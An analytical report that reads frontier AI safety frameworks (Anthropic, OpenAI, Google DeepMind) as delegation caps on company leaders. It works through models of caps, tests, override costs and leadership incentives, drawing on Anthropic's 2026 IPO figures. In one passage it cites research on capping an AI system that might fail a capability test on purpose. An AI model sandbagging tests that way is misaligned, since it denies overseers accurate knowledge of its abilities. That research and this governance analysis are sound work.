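# Frontier AI safety frameworks as limits on company leaders' discretion

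## Safety frameworks and the problem of delegation

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable AI models describes the dangerous abilities it will test for, the protections it will add if a model has them, and how it will decide whether to go ahead. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) classes these documents as risk management policies. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Each company wrote its own framework, and the framework limits what that company's leaders may do.

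Economists have long studied how much freedom to give someone who knows more than you do but wants something slightly different, a problem they call optimal delegation. One can read a safety framework as an answer to roughly this problem.

### What a framework contains

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets capability thresholds, which are described abilities that call for stronger protection once a model has them. For biological and chemical risk, a model reaches the High threshold if it can meaningfully help "novice" actors, people with only basic technical training, create known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model, and suitable security controls while it is still developing it. A model reaches the next threshold,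 Critical, if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Safeguards then apply during development even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, approves the threat models behind the thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review the outcome, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight.

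METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, identifies nine recurring parts of the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Besides capability thresholds and deployment safeguards, they include protection of the model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) against theft, conditions for halting deployment or development, rules on how and when to test, arrangements for accountability, and a procedure for revising the document. All twelve frameworks in the December 2025 edition had accountability arrangements and a revision procedure, nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development. The three without capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) offer less support for the delegation reading, though METR finds conditions for halting deployment in Naver's framework and for halting development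 in NVIDIA's.

The spread of safety frameworks was quick at first and then stalled. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three companies. By then, sixteen companies had promised to publish one by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's March 2025 edition lists twelve published frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives "at least 12" in its November update and says the number more than doubled that year. METR's December edition names the same twelve companies as its March one, so the growth came early in 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows six signatories with no framework at that point, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier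 Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a Californian law known as SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026.

### Delegation in words

Suppose a firm's head office must decide how much to spend on a new factory. The plant manager knows the local market and head office doesn't, but the manager prefers a somewhat larger factory than is best for the owners. If head office sets the budget itself, it can't use what the manager knows. If it leaves the decision to the manager, it pays for a factory that is a bit too big every time. It could instead set a ceiling and let the manager choose any budget below it. When the market is poor, the manager doesn't want to waste money and picks a modest budget, which is what head office wanted. When the market is good, the ceiling keeps the manager from overspending. However, the ceiling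 will occasionally rule out a larger factory that the market would have justified.

Economists call head office the principal and the manager the agent. The delegation set is the set of options the agent may choose from without asking, and a cap is a delegation set that allows everything up to a limit and nothing beyond it. The agent's preference for bigger factories is called the bias. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) includes other examples, such as Congress and federal agencies, or a regulator that lets a monopolist choose its prices. It justifies a cap for the reason given above, that the agent would choose higher actions too often if the principal allowed them.

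In much of economics, the remedy for a misbehaving manager is to pay for good behavior. Delegation theory deals with cases where that remedy fails. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study a principal who faces an informed but biased agent and cannot commit to payments that depend on what the agent does or reports. The principal can only decide which choices to leave open. The literature goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, treats his 1978 dissertation and 1984 paper as the founding works.

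The assumption about payments is only approximately true for AI developers. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish its framework or for making false statements about compliance. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. To remove the conflict through payments, somebody would have to charge the company, for each extra step of access, roughly the value of the harm that step does to everyone else. California's law does not attempt this. A board is better placed to use payments, since it sets the chief executive's pay.

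A principal can also take a middle course between forbidding a choice and putting a price on it. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) describes a strand of the theory in which the principal uses bureaucracy to make some choices more burdensome, by demanding longer justifications and more approvals for them. Safety frameworks work in a similar way. Reviews, committee sign-offs and public explanations rarely make a release impossible, but they slow it down and make mistakes more embarrassing. In this report, the departure cost is the total burden on leadership of getting past a limit.

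### Reading a framework as a delegation set

The correspondence runs as follows.

| In the theory | In a safety framework |
| --- | --- |
| Agent | The developer's leadership |
| Action | The level of access, from 0 (the model is locked away) to 1 (full release with no added safeguards) |
| Hidden fact | What leadership knows about how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work |
| Bias | The pull towards more access than the principal would want on the same evidence |
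| Delegation set | The levels of access that the thresholds and required safeguards leave open |

In the OpenAI example, the company may give a model below every threshold any level of access up to 1. Once tests show that the model has reached High, the maximum drops to the level of access that the safeguards can support.

It seems fairly safe to assume that companies know things the principal doesn't. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) lists datasets, model architectures, weights and training procedures among the things that providers know and regulators don't. But the hidden fact that matters to the principal is risk, and the frameworks set their thresholds in terms of capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that limits on risk itself would be more principled, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and capabilities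 are easier to evaluate. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. In delegation terms, the cap depends on a rough signal of the hidden fact. The company also usually runs the tests and interprets the results itself. The paper warns that limits on risk may encourage artificially low risk estimates, and the same temptation presumably applies when a company judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

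Discretion over a range is also useful only if the agent's preferences depend on the facts. The plant manager's ceiling works because the manager wants a smaller factory when the market is poor. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) considers an agent who wants the same thing whatever the facts are. That agent chooses the top of any range he is given, so the principal gains nothing from his knowledge. If AI leaders wanted maximum release regardless of the evidence, there would be no case for leaving them discretion over a range. But they seem to respond to evidence. OpenAI says it held back its model GPT‑6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. This is only modest evidence, because it is the company's account of its own motives and outside pressure could have produced the same decision.

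Leaders may also have less of the private evidence than the model assumes. *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs*, a research agenda, points out that the senior managers of a large company cannot know everything that goes on in it. The people who run the tests hold some of the evidence.

Applying delegation theory to safety frameworks is an interpretation. The frameworks that METR excerpts use risk-management terms such as thresholds, safeguards and mitigations, and no published paper appears to apply delegation theory to them in full. The closest work treats the AI system, rather than company leaders, as the agent. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) derives optimal caps on what an AI may do, given its score on a test that it might fail on purpose. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Liang on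 delegating to an AI whose alignment is unknown, and Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies the economics and law of agency to the same relationship. These results do not automatically carry over to company leaders, because a designer can cut an AI system off from its tools or the internet, and nobody has comparable control over a chief executive.

Other papers model the companies, but without a delegation set. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* analyzes when a regulator can enforce a rule against providers who hold private information. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a regulator, the maker of a general-purpose model and a firm that adapts it, and finds that a weak safety minimum for the adapting firm alone can lower safety. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) studies the frameworks themselves, scoring twelve of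 them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

### Who is the principal?

In the factory example the principal writes the agent's limits, but in AI the agent usually writes its own. How much this difference weakens the comparison depends on whose interests the limits are meant to serve.

The arrangement looks worst if the principal is the public, with government acting for it. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to say how much risk is too much, and regulators do so in other industries. US aviation guidance, for example, puts the acceptable chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour, and manufacturers don't choose that figure. California's SB 53 instead requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, but lets the developer decide what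 it contains. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly has signatories define their own risk tiers. A companion measure, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), has signatories base go/no-go decisions on whether those risks are acceptable.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), offers a defence of this. It describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma: acting early may entrench bad policy, and waiting may leave people exposed. The law therefore trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it empowers government bodies to check their claims. On that account, the government doesn't yet know enough to write the delegation set, so it lets companies draft it and learns from the drafts. This resembles what delegation theory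 calls veto delegation, in which the agent proposes and the principal accepts or refuses, except that California can't refuse. The duties listed by the National Law Review include publication, yearly review and incident reports, but not state approval of a framework's content. At federal level, even the checking is hard to see from outside. The White House asks companies to submit new models voluntarily before release, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the standards it applies were confidential.

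If the board is the principal, it is not strange for managers to draft the framework that limits them, since managers routinely write policies that directors then approve. The interests of individual senior leaders can conflict with those of the firm, which *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs* treats as a variant of the principal-agent problem. Veto delegation fits this relationship fairly well. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February 2026 version, Zvi Mowshowitz counts the veto points for big advances in capability among the policy's more meaningful parts. The vetoes belong to the chief executive, another senior officer, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Because the chief executive is on that list, some of the vetoes belong to the agent. A board also relies on management for most of what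 it knows, and its view of acceptable risk need not be the public's. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the fuller frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack clear decision authority, which makes it hard to say who the agent is.

The remaining candidate is the company today, setting limits on the company later. Today's leaders can foresee that in two years they will have an expensive finished model, an impatient sales team and a rival about to launch, so they write the limits now, while the temptation is weak. On this reading, the agent can draft the limits without any awkwardness, because principal and agent are the same people at different dates, and nobody is better placed to predict the bias. Enforcement is the weak point, because the people who write the limits can also rewrite them. METR's *Published company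 policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz concludes that the policy rests on trust, because the company can change its contents at any time. In a companion post he argues that Anthropic broke promises other people had relied on and lost credibility as a result. If he is right, the risk of losing credibility is most of what holds a company to the limits it sets itself.

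Revising a framework doesn't prove weakness, however. A rule written in 2023 concerned models that nobody had yet seen, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. Leaders know more later than they did when they wrote the rule, which is the usual reason for leaving an agent some discretion. But outsiders often can't tell whether a company moved a threshold because it learned something new or because it gave in to the temptation the threshold was meant to resist. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Reading frameworks as self-binding accounts only for developers' willingness.

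The size of the bias also depends on who the principal is, because bias is the gap between what the principal and the company's leaders want. If the principal is the public, the bias includes every harm to people outside the company. If it is the board, the bias is only the difference between what the chief executive and the directors want. If it is the company's earlier self, the bias comes only from the pressure of the moment. The same clause can therefore allow about the right amount of discretion for a board and far too much for the public.

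## What delegation theory prescribes

How much discretion leaders should have depends on the size of their bias, and economists have a standard model for calculating one from the other. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, but it is crude, and a few of its assumptions matter a good deal for AI.

Each new AI model has a level of access, θ (theta), that would be best for the principal, from 0 (locked away) to 1 (full release). Leadership knows θ, but the principal knows only that every value is equally likely. When leadership chooses a level of access a, the principal loses (a − θ)², so doubling the mistake quadruples the loss. Leadership loses (a − θ − b)², so its preferred level also depends on θ but is always higher than the principal's by b. The next section discusses why AI leaders might lean this way, and how strongly.

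### The best cap

If the principal sets a cap, c, leadership chooses its preferred level, θ + b, when that is below the cap and chooses c otherwise. When θ is below c − b, access exceeds θ by b and the principal loses b². When θ is above c − b, access is c and the principal loses (c − θ)².

Raising the cap c slightly changes nothing in cases where leadership was already below it. Where the cap binds, access rises a little, which is good for the principal if θ is above c and bad if θ is below c. At the best cap these two effects balance, so c equals the average θ among the cases where the cap binds. Those cases run from θ = c − b to θ = 1, so their average is (1 + c − b)/2, and setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the same condition for a general distribution of θ and notes that the best cap falls as the bias rises.

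When b = 0.2, the best cap on access is 0.8, and it binds when θ exceeds 0.6. The principal's expected loss is then b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.029. With full discretion the loss would be 0.2² = 0.040 in every case, and with no discretion (access fixed at 0.5 for every model) the expected loss would be 1/12, or 0.083. The textbook figure of 0.040 assumes that leadership can choose access above 1. If access cannot exceed 1, which is full release, the expected loss under full discretion is 0.035.

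| Bias b | Best cap | Expected loss with that cap | Expected loss with full discretion, scale ending at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0093 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0293 | 0.0347 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0540 | 0.0720 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.1667 |

When the bias b is small, the principal gets most of the benefit by letting leadership decide, and the cap adds a little more. Once b passes about 0.33, full discretion is worse for the principal than ignoring leadership's knowledge. At b = 0.5, the best cap is so low that leadership always chooses it and has no real discretion.

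This result is awkward for safety frameworks because the cap binds only on the safest models, those with high θ. A model that the principal would give no access to still gets access of 0.2, well below the cap of 0.8. The principal can't tell which model is dangerous, and a fixed cap low enough to restrict that model would also restrict every harmless one. This is the main reason to make limits depend on test results.

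The squared loss also treats releasing too much and releasing too little as equally bad, which few people would accept where the harm might be a pandemic. If overshooting is λ times as bad for the principal as undershooting by the same distance, the same balancing argument gives a best cap of 1 − b√λ. When overshooting is four times as bad, the cap for b = 0.2 drops from 0.8 to 0.6. This adjustment is an inference from the model, and it shows only which cap is best. Some other kind of limit might do better.

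### When a cap is the best kind of limit

A principal can set limits other than a cap. It could allow only three levels of access, or every level except a band in the middle. Much of the theory since Bengt Holmström's original work is about when a principal can ignore these more complicated rules.

According to Amador and Bagwell's *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (2013), Holmström mostly looked for the best single interval, meaning a range with no holes, and proved for one quadratic example that no other set could do better. A cap is an interval with no effective lower limit. Ball and Gao credit him with the proof for the case above, with uniform θ, squared losses and constant bias. Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the bias change linearly with θ. They found that an interval remains best unless the bias is very sensitive to θ, in which case the principal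 should offer just two actions.

Alonso and Matouschek kept the squared losses but allowed any pattern of bias. They found the exact condition under which an interval is best and showed that it holds when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Amador and Bagwell later went beyond squared losses. One of their simpler results covers the case where the agent always wants more than the principal does, and the size of the conflict depends on the action and not on the hidden fact. A cap is then best in a broad range of settings if high values of the hidden fact are at least as likely as low ones and the agent's welfare is never more than twice as sharply curved as the principal's. The second condition limits how much more the agent can mind small misses than the principal does.

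With a constant bias and squared losses, a plain cap can still be the best limit when higher values of θ are less likely, as long as the likelihood doesn't fall too fast. In Ball and Gao's version, the proportional rate of decline must stay below 1/b. For b = 0.2, this means the likelihood must not halve over any stretch of θ shorter than about 0.14. If safe models are very rare compared with dangerous ones, a plain cap may no longer be the best limit.

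Removing some middle options can then be better. Suppose b is still 0.2 and the cap is still 0.8, but every level of access strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 is forbidden. Leaders who would have chosen a level in that band now choose 0.4 if θ is between 0.2 and 0.3, which is closer to what the principal wants, and 0.6 if θ is between 0.3 and 0.4, which is further away. When all values of θ are equally likely, the principal's expected loss rises by about 0.0007. The loss falls if more than about 58% of the cases with θ between 0.2 and 0.4 are below 0.3, assuming cases are spread evenly within each half of that range. Amador and Bagwell give the general version of this calculation: removing middle actions is less likely to help when higher states are more common, or when the bias is greater in those states.

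Ball and Gao give a different reason for leaving a gap in the permitted actions. In their model, the agent doesn't know the hidden fact at first and must spend effort to find it out. An agent who stayed ignorant would choose the action that looks best on average, so the principal forbids that action and those near it to make staying ignorant less attractive. The principal may even permit one very high action that both sides agree is too high in every state, because the prospect of using it in extreme cases encourages the agent to investigate. This seems relevant to AI developers, since somebody has to run expensive tests before leadership knows much about θ. A framework that allows a middling release without testing weakens the company's incentive to test.

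Delegation theory also covers limits that people set on themselves. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study someone who will learn later how much they need to spend and expects to be tempted to spend too much. They show that choosing limits for one's later self leads to a principal-agent problem, and that the solution always includes a minimum level of savings. A savings minimum caps spending, so a company that worries about its own future impatience has much the same reason to adopt a cap as a board that worries about its chief executive. Halac and Yared apply a similar approach to governments that are biased towards spending now, in a setting where only the government observes economic shocks and those shocks persist from one period to the next.

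Caps are also common in trade agreements. World Trade Organization members promise not to raise a tariff above an agreed ceiling, and Amador and Bagwell report that most of them commonly charge less than the ceiling allows. In their model, a government sets its tariff at the ceiling when political pressure is strong and prefers a lower tariff when pressure is weak. Similarly, the cap of 0.8 in the AI example has no effect 60% of the time. So if a developer has never run into its own framework, that doesn't settle whether the framework is empty or restrains it. To tell, outsiders need to know what leadership would have done without the limit, which is hard to find out.

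### Not knowing the odds

There is no long record of how dangerous new AI models turn out to be, so the assumption that every θ is equally likely is a guess. Two teams of economists independently studied delegation without assuming how likely each θ is. One result was *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026). The teams then combined their work in *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026).

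Both papers judge a rule by the principal's worst-case loss. He and colleagues find that no fixed set of options can guarantee a loss below b² or 1/4, whichever is smaller. If leadership's choice responds to the facts at all, then for some θ the set contains leadership's favourite option, or one worse for the principal, and the principal suffers the full bias. Full discretion achieves the best guarantee when b is at most 1/2, and fixing access at 1/2 does so when b is larger.

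This is only a weak argument against caps. With b = 0.2, a cap of 0.8 has the same worst-case loss as full discretion. The principal loses 0.04 when θ is at most 0.6 or exactly 1, and less in between. A cap below 0.8 has a larger worst-case loss, because it leaves a perfectly safe model more than 0.2 short of full release. So a principal who is unsure about the odds can set the cap at 1 − b without increasing the worst-case loss, and gains something if the odds are close to even.

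The principal can do better by setting part of the limit at random. In the optimal rule of He and colleagues, leadership can always choose a low default level of access, but never the options just above it. Beyond this gap, leadership may sometimes choose freely from a range whose ends the principal draws at random. For example, when b = 1/2, the principal could fix access at 1/4 with probability 1/3 and let leadership choose anything from 1/2 to 1 with probability 2/3. The fixed level does badly on safe models and the range does badly on dangerous ones, so mixing them cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.19. The best random rule cuts it to about 0.17.

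The improvement nearly vanishes for smaller biases. At b = 0.2, the formulas give a default of 0.198 and a gap ending at 0.202, and the guarantee improves only from 0.0400 to 0.0393. That gain is too small to justify a developer's board introducing a lottery.

He and colleagues also describe an equivalent procedure that looks more like a corporate approval process. The principal announces the minimum access that leadership may take if it leaves the default. Leadership then decides whether to apply, and the application succeeds with a fixed probability. Leadership must know the announced level before applying; otherwise, the two procedures are not generally equivalent. A review committee whose answers leadership can't predict might have a similar effect, but the comparison is loose because the theorem requires carefully chosen probabilities.

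McGovern and colleagues find that the best rule depends on where the bias is largest. If the bias grows with θ and is small at the bottom, the best rule gives the agent exactly what he wants at low θ and restrains him only at higher θ. Limits on the most dangerous AI models therefore do little good if leaders and the public nearly agree about those models. If leaders want significantly more access than the public even to those models, the principal has to restrain them there as well. McGovern and colleagues also find that the principal gains nothing by linking several decisions when the conflict has the same form in each, so a framework with separate limits for, say, biology and cyberattacks needn't be worse than one with a combined risk budget.

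The principal may not know the size of the bias either. He and colleagues prove that if the principal knows only the largest bias leadership might have, the rule designed for that bias still gives the best guarantee. This supports erring on the strict side. But worst-case reasoning is demanding, and *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), which studies an AI system as the agent, instead lets the designer weigh the best case against the worst.

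A principal with a rough idea of how likely each bias is can use a simpler rule. If the bias is independent of θ, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias (an extension of the calculation above). For example, if the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best cap is about 0.78, slightly tighter than the best cap of 0.8 for a known bias of 0.2. Uncertainty about leaders' motives is therefore a reason for a slightly tighter cap, even when the expected bias stays the same.

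### Limits that depend on a test

A capability threshold can constrain the dangerous models that a single cap lets through. Suppose a test reveals only whether θ is above or below 0.5. Models that cross the threshold are in the lower, more dangerous half. Repeating the earlier calculation for each half gives a cap b below the top of that half. For b = 0.2, the caps are 0.3 for models that cross the threshold and 0.8 for the rest. The principal's expected loss falls from 0.029 to 0.019, and all of the improvement comes from the dangerous half.

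The better the tests, the less discretion leadership should have, because its judgment is useful only for facts that the tests miss. Once a test can place θ within a band narrower than 2b (0.4 here), the best policy is to fix the level of access at the middle of the band and give leadership no choice. With three equal bands and a fixed level for each, the expected loss is about 0.009.

All this assumes that somebody applies the test honestly. Suppose instead that leadership decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and faces no penalty for deciding either way. Take a model with θ = 0.4, which leadership would like to release at 0.6. The cap is 0.3 if leadership classes the model as dangerous, but it can have 0.6 if it classes the model as safe, so it will class the model as safe.

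Let D(s) be the set of actions that a test result s leaves open. An agent that can freely choose which result applies can choose any action in any of these sets, so its effective delegation set is their union. When the sets are caps, their union is the set allowed by the loosest cap. In the example, the cap of 0.3 has no effect and the expected loss returns to 0.029. If the framework sets no limit on models below the threshold, the union is the whole scale and the loss is 0.035. This union argument is an inference from the standard model, not a published theorem about safety frameworks. It implies that a principal can't make a framework stricter by adding thresholds or tightening the caps above them, as long as leadership is free to choose which cap applies.

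The remedy is to have someone other than leadership produce the test result. *Optimal Contingent Delegation* (Gan, Hu and Weng, 2022) studies two agents, each of whom cares only about how well his own action fits his own circumstances. Each agent's permitted actions depend on the other's report, so neither can widen his own options by distorting his report. An outside tester with no stake in the release would put leadership in much the same position. Company staff could do so only if leadership can't pressure them.

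In practice, misclassifying a model has consequences. The test results leave a record, the staff who ran the tests may object, and a false public statement can bring a fine. The useful question is then how severe these consequences must be to deter misclassification.

### The price of getting past a limit

Amador and Bagwell formalize the idea of burdensome choices. Their principal may permit "exceptional" actions only if the agent goes through wasteful procedures, which economists call money burning because nobody receives what the agent gives up. Their condition for a plain cap to be best is harder to meet when the principal's welfare is more sharply curved than the agent's. Ambrus and Egorov (2017), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, similarly find that money burning is more likely when the principal is more sensitive to the choice of action than the agent is. The public is probably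 more sensitive than an AI company to the company's choices, at least for the most dangerous models, so the theory offers some support for override clauses that are slow and painful to use.

Other papers also find that costly exceptions can be worth allowing. Amador and Bagwell (2020), in *Money burning in the theory of delegation*, give conditions under which the best contract includes them. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, correct two results in the savings model and show that the best plan for one's later self can include money burning, even in the state where the need for cash is greatest. Susanne Lohmann similarly studies central banks that a government can overrule at a cost.

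The following rule, like the union argument, is an inference from the standard model. Suppose leadership faces a fixed cap c, and departing from it brings a loss of K, measured on the same scale as leadership's other losses. If leadership departs, it loses K and takes its favourite level, θ + b. If it complies, it is held at c and loses (θ + b − c)². So it departs when (θ + b − c)² is greater than K, which means when θ exceeds c − b + √K.

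The principal sees the same departure differently. Complying costs the principal (θ − c)² and a departure costs it b², so it gains only when θ exceeds c + b. For every departure to help the principal, leadership's trigger point must be at least as high as the principal's:

c − b + √K ≥ c + b, which means K ≥ 4b².

For b = 0.2, the penalty for departing must be at least 0.16, which equals leadership's loss from being held 2b, or 0.4, below the access it wants. The minimum penalty grows with the square of the bias, so doubling the bias quadruples it.

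The test example illustrates this number. Suppose the test has put a model in the dangerous half, so its cap is 0.3. Tests sometimes give false alarms, so θ may be higher than 0.5.

| Departure cost K | Leadership departs when θ exceeds | Result for the principal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | Departures hurt for θ between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.3 | Departures hurt for θ between 0.3 and 0.5 |
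| 0.16 | 0.5 | Every departure corrects a false alarm |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | Every departure helps, but false alarms between 0.5 and 0.6 stand |

At a cost of 0.16, leadership overrides the limit exactly when the test misjudged the model. A higher cost protects the principal from bad overrides but also blocks some good ones, so making overrides impossible isn't ideal either, unless the tests are very reliable or too much access is much worse than too little. If too much access is four times as bad as too little, the same steps raise the required cost from 4b² (0.16) to 9b² (0.36).

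The rule assumes that the bias is constant, that leadership knows θ, and that K stays the same however far leadership goes beyond the cap. It also assumes that leadership can choose its favourite level after departing from the cap, which isn't true near the top of the scale. The 4b² threshold is therefore exact only for caps up to 1 − 2b, or 0.6 here. For a higher cap, leadership can't overshoot as far, and K = 2b(1 − c) is enough. This is only 0.08 for the best fixed cap of 0.8, where an override would reduce the principal's expected loss by just 0.002. Override clauses are mainly useful for caps that turn out too tight, either because a test gave a wrong result or because the limit was written years earlier for a different kind of model.

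The most fragile assumption is that only leadership bears the cost. If the principal also bears K, as it would if the cost were a delay to a useful product, then the departure that leadership is only just willing to make always harms the principal, however large K is. Some departures at much higher θ may still help. The cost should therefore fall on the people who decide, for example through their pay or a public explanation under their own names. A long delay is a worse instrument because users bear part of the cost.

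Leadership can get past a limit by using an override clause, classifying the model as below the threshold, or rewriting the framework. Each route has its own cost, and leadership will take the one with the lowest cost, so the effective K is the smallest of the three. Suppose an override costs 0.20 because the board must approve it, but leadership can change the threshold at a cost of 0.04. The effective K is then 0.04. Requiring more signatures for an override would not constrain leadership any further, and might make the framework look stricter while leadership changed the threshold instead.

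Loosening a threshold by rewriting it also affects more releases than an override, which frees only one model, because it frees every later model that would have hit the old threshold. If a rewrite loses the company 0.16 in reputation and leadership expects it to ease four releases, the loss per release is again 0.04. But outsiders can notice a rewrite more easily than a generous reading of a test, provided the company publishes the old version alongside the new one.

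*Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek 2007) studies limits that nobody outside enforces. A long-lived principal deals with a series of short-lived agents, so future dealings can sustain today's arrangement. When biases are small, letting agents decide up to a threshold is best for almost all distributions of the hidden fact. This is mildly encouraging for caps without an outside enforcer, but less so for AI companies that expect a few releases in the next two years to decide who wins the market, because a company that doesn't expect to need its reputation for long has little reason to protect it.

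### Five tests for a framework

Nobody can measure b or K for a real company, so we can't calculate whether a framework meets the model's conditions. The model still suggests which features to look for, and five questions cover them.

1. **Is there a real cap?** The framework must rule out some level of access that leadership would plausibly want. A cap can be real even if it seldom binds. A promise to weigh the risks before release, with no level of access excluded, leaves leadership with the whole scale.

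2. **Is the cap tighter where the bias is larger?** The best cap falls as b rises, so limits should be strictest for the decisions where leaders gain most from going ahead. A limit that loosens when the pressure to release grows, as some clauses about rival developers allow, needs a separate justification.

3. **Who judges whether a model has met a threshold?** If leadership judges and pays nothing for a convenient answer, only the loosest limit in the document counts. Outside testers, or internal testers whom leadership can't overrule or replace, make the stricter limits effective.

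4. **What does departure cost?** The relevant figure is the cost of the cheapest route, whether that is an override, a reclassification or a rewrite. It should rise steeply with the bias, and it should fall on the people who make the decision. A requirement to write an internal memo is unlikely to come close to 4b² when a release is worth billions of dollars.

5. **Who can rewrite the limit?** If leadership can, the framework binds it only as far as a rewrite is costly. A useful rewriting procedure makes it expensive to loosen a threshold under pressure without making it equally expensive to change one that new evidence has shown to be wrong. Approval by people who don't gain from the next release helps, and so does a delay before a looser limit takes effect.

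## How strongly leaders gain from deploying

A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose a good deal about what its owners stand to gain. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, amended the filing in November and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. There is much less evidence for OpenAI, which has filed only confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has pushed its listing to next year. The figures below are therefore Anthropic's.

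### What a release is worth

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. By the end of October, annualized revenue was about $81 billion, up $10 billion from a month earlier, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*.

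As a crude estimate, if a single new model brought in one month's growth of that size, releasing it a month late would cost about $0.8 billion in revenue, a twelfth of $10 billion. The loss would be larger if customers switched to a rival in the meantime and stayed. But some growth comes from models already on sale, so an ordinary release could be worth much less.

Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments outside this total. Many of the agreements are non-cancellable or require payment regardless of use. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of about $103 billion a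 year once suppliers have delivered the capacity, which is more than Anthropic was earning even at October's rate.

A fixed bill doesn't change what one more step of access earns, so in the simple model it adds nothing to the bias. It matters if the company might be unable to pay. The owners of a company close to bankruptcy have little left to lose and may prefer a risky release to certain failure. Anthropic seems far from bankruptcy. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and owed $69.8 billion of its commitments within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The listing and a private share sale have since raised more than $100 billion. The danger would come later, if revenue stalled while Anthropic still had to pay for computing power.

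Leaders' personal gains come mostly from the share price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 the next day, which valued the company at around $2 trillion (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, the chief executive, including some options and some shares that he only votes on others' behalf. Each dollar on the share price is therefore worth up to $245 million to him. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but this reduces their bias toward deploying by less than 80%, since they presumably also want the causes they support to have more money.

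Employees also gain from deployment. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold equity worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. These employees include the people who test the models, so a framework that relies on internal testers to restrain leaders relies on people whose savings rise and fall with the same share price.

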